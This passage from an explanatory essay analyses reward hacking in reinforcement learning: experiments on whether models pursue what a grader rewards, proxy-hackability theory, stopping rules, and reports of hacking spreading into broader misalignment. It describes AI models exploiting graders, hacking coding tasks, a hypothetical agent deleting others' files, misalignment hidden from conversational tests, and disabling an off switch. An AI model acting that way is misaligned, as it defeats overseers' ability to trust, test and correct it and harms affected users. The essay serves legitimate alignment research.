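If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. Using two copies with opposite beliefs rules out other explanations, such as the model using comprehensions more just because the documents mention them.

The gap grew during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader stayed fairly flat and close to zero. On two honesty tests, the late checkpoint's behavior also depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

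These results count against the view that reward only weakly influences what trained models pursue. They don't show that the models value reward for its own sake, because the test can't distinguish that from seeking approval as a means to something else. They also don't show convergence to the proxy optimum, because a policy that does whatever it believes the grader rewards can still fall far short of that optimum if it doesn't know what the grader would reward most.

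A policy can also exploit a grader without any such beliefs. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that, out of narrow habit, always marks difficult tests to be skipped. So Turner could be right about what trained agents pursue even if exploits still become more common during training.

### When a proxy can never mislead

Using the theory of Skalse and colleagues, we can state exactly which policies a safety argument has to cover. An unhackable proxy never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, though it may rank them equally when the true reward does not. Whether such a proxy exists depends on the set of policies.

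Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, so it has eight possible policies if it makes no random choices. It earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Pair of policies that the proxy ranks the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
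| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

In the first row, the proxy gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. It can do so once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, every day, earns 1 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on 90% of days earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

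The same thing happens in general. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all situations s and actions a

Suppose a set of policies includes every small change to at least one of its members. Unless the proxy and true rewards favor exactly the same changes, some small change raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues use this to prove that a proxy is unhackable on such a set only if it ranks all the policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The result holds for the set of all probabilistic policies and for the set of policies whose proxy reward is within any fixed distance of the maximum, so ignoring low-scoring policies doesn't help.

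A finite set of policies has only finitely many pairs to order correctly. If we gradually change a copy of the true reward toward one that would reverse some pair, those two policies must tie first. At the first tie, the proxy differs from the true reward but doesn't put any pair in the wrong order. As long as we avoid making every policy equal, this gives an unhackable proxy that isn't trivial.

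*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects one detail of the theorem, which fails if all the visit counts lie on a single line, as they always do with just two policies. If one of the two has a higher true reward, any proxy that isn't constant must either rank them the same way or reverse their order.

### Whether exploration limits restrict the policies enough

Exploration limits can restrict the set of policies enough to make a proxy unhackable, but the proxy may become hackable if the agent tries a policy outside that set. Suppose a proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, and the robot only ever does nothing, cleans the attic, cleans the attic and bedroom, or cleans all three rooms. The proxy scores these policies 0, 1, 1 and 1, and their true scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. It is therefore unhackable on this set, though it is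 hackable on the set of all eight policies. If the robot then tries cleaning the bedroom and kitchen without the attic, the proxy gives that policy 0 despite its true score of 2, and ranks it below cleaning only the attic, which has a true score of 1.

A real training run also produces a finite set of policies. Three hundred updates give at most 301, counting the starting one. The theorem then implies that some useful unhackable proxy exists for those policies, provided their visit counts don't lie on a line, but not that the developers chose that proxy. They also couldn't easily find it in advance, because changing the proxy changes which policies the run produces.

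The set of policies that training reaches is also unstable for other reasons. It varies with the random samples, and Deng and colleagues saw the onset of hacking vary even between repeats of the same setup. A longer run or a novelty bonus adds policies that earlier runs never reached. A KL budget doesn't solve the problem. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, the budget permits every sufficiently small change to it, so the impossibility result applies to the permitted policies too.

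Still, many reversals are harmless in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict because it counts policies that training would almost never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would undervalue solving climate change, but this matters little because the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. The researchers stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking, and suggest that future work weight reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. Exposure does something similar for individual exploits.

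### Stopping before the true reward falls

Skalse and colleagues concluded that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting either the possible policies or the optimization. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studied how to limit the optimization by stopping at the right time.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. These points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in which points score higher. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face instead. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

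In their 2023 experiments on small simulated environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rest had no such drop, which counts against the third step of the convergence argument as a general rule. However, many of the proxies were close to the true reward because the researchers made them by mixing it with a second random reward. They also calculated the policies from complete knowledge of each environment, so the results did not depend on exploration. Later experiments on language models, such as Wong and colleagues' 2026 comparison of hard and easy problems, also found that the result depends on the task.

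Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for developers who know that the two rewards are at most an angle θ apart. A small change in behavior can lower the true reward only if its direction is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's. Training should therefore stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (size of the change in behavior) < sin(θ) · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, measured only along directions in which behavior can change. It is the largest gain that one unit of change could produce. If θ is 30 degrees, sin(θ) is 0.5, so training stops once each unit of change earns less than half that maximum.

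The rule prevented a drop in true reward in all the 2023 experiments, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall, even if most would keep rising. If developers underestimate the angle, the guarantee no longer holds. Estimating visit counts also takes a lot of resources in large environments. For language models trained on human preferences, Aouad and colleagues' 2026 limit is a different guide, based on the number of comparisons.

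Exploration limits are a poor substitute for a stopping rule. They halt progress when the policy stops finding better samples, which has no connection to when true reward starts to fall. The halt may also be temporary. A stopping rule would end training when proxy reward levels off, but a developer who continues through the plateau gives rare exploits more chances to appear.

### From "far from optimal" to "safe"

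A large shortfall shows only that a policy earns much less than the maximum proxy reward, so the policy may still be harmful. For example, if the maximum reward is 1, a policy that earns it through a harmful shortcut in 30% of rollouts and earns nothing in the rest has a shortfall of 0.70. The honest policy in the coding example does no harm and has a shortfall of 0.02. In Çağatan and Zhao's Absent Supervisor game, the smaller model did worse than the larger one on both the proxy and the intended objective. When the shortfall is large, the main danger is exploits that are easy to find, because a policy can learn them early and then stop improving.

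Harm depends on what an exploit does as well as how often it occurs. Suppose a coding agent deletes other people's files in one of every 1,000 tasks to make its program run faster. If rewards range from 0 to 1, this changes its average reward by at most 0.001, so its distance from the proxy optimum barely changes. But over ten million tasks, the agent would delete files about 10,000 times.

What a policy learns from an exploit can matter more than the reward it earns. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, Anthropic found that reward hacking in training led to wider misalignment, but that telling the model that hacking was acceptable removed blatant misalignment almost completely. The instruction didn't change which behavior the grader rewarded. Comparing the models trained with and without it to the proxy optimum would therefore not show how they differ, which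 contradicts the claim that a policy's inner workings become irrelevant.

A model can also look safer than it is if it is tested only in conversation. According to the same news report, further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversational tests, but it remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent.

### From "exploits get found" to "behaves as the optimum would"

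A policy that exploits its grader won't necessarily do whatever scores highest. A proxy optimum uses the best exploit wherever that scores higher than honest work, but trained policies often use one that was merely easy to find. In half of the 12 runs where Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation, the first pattern to spread was not the one that the judge accepted most often. Yudelson and Ivanov's models had learned to hack coding tasks, yet rarely looked for the reward function in a maze where finding it would have increased their reward.

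An observed exploit is good evidence that similar exploits will appear, especially if the policy has started to reason about its grader. It is much weaker evidence that the policy will find a complicated strategy that no run has sampled and that would earn only slightly more reward. Anyone who predicts such a strategy has to explain how the policy would come to try it, whether through partial rewards, prior knowledge, planning or generalization from a milder exploit.

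According to Skalse and colleagues, Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimal policies tend to seek power for most reward functions and in most of the environments they considered. For example, an AI system might disable its off switch because it can earn more reward while it keeps running. The theorem describes optimal policies, so applying it to a trained policy requires either evidence that training produced the relevant behavior or a separate proof for suboptimal policies. Without either, we can't rule out that a trained policy would never try to disable the switch.

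Dangerous behavior also does not show that a policy is close to its proxy optimum. Nobody had shown that the model Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments was close to its own.
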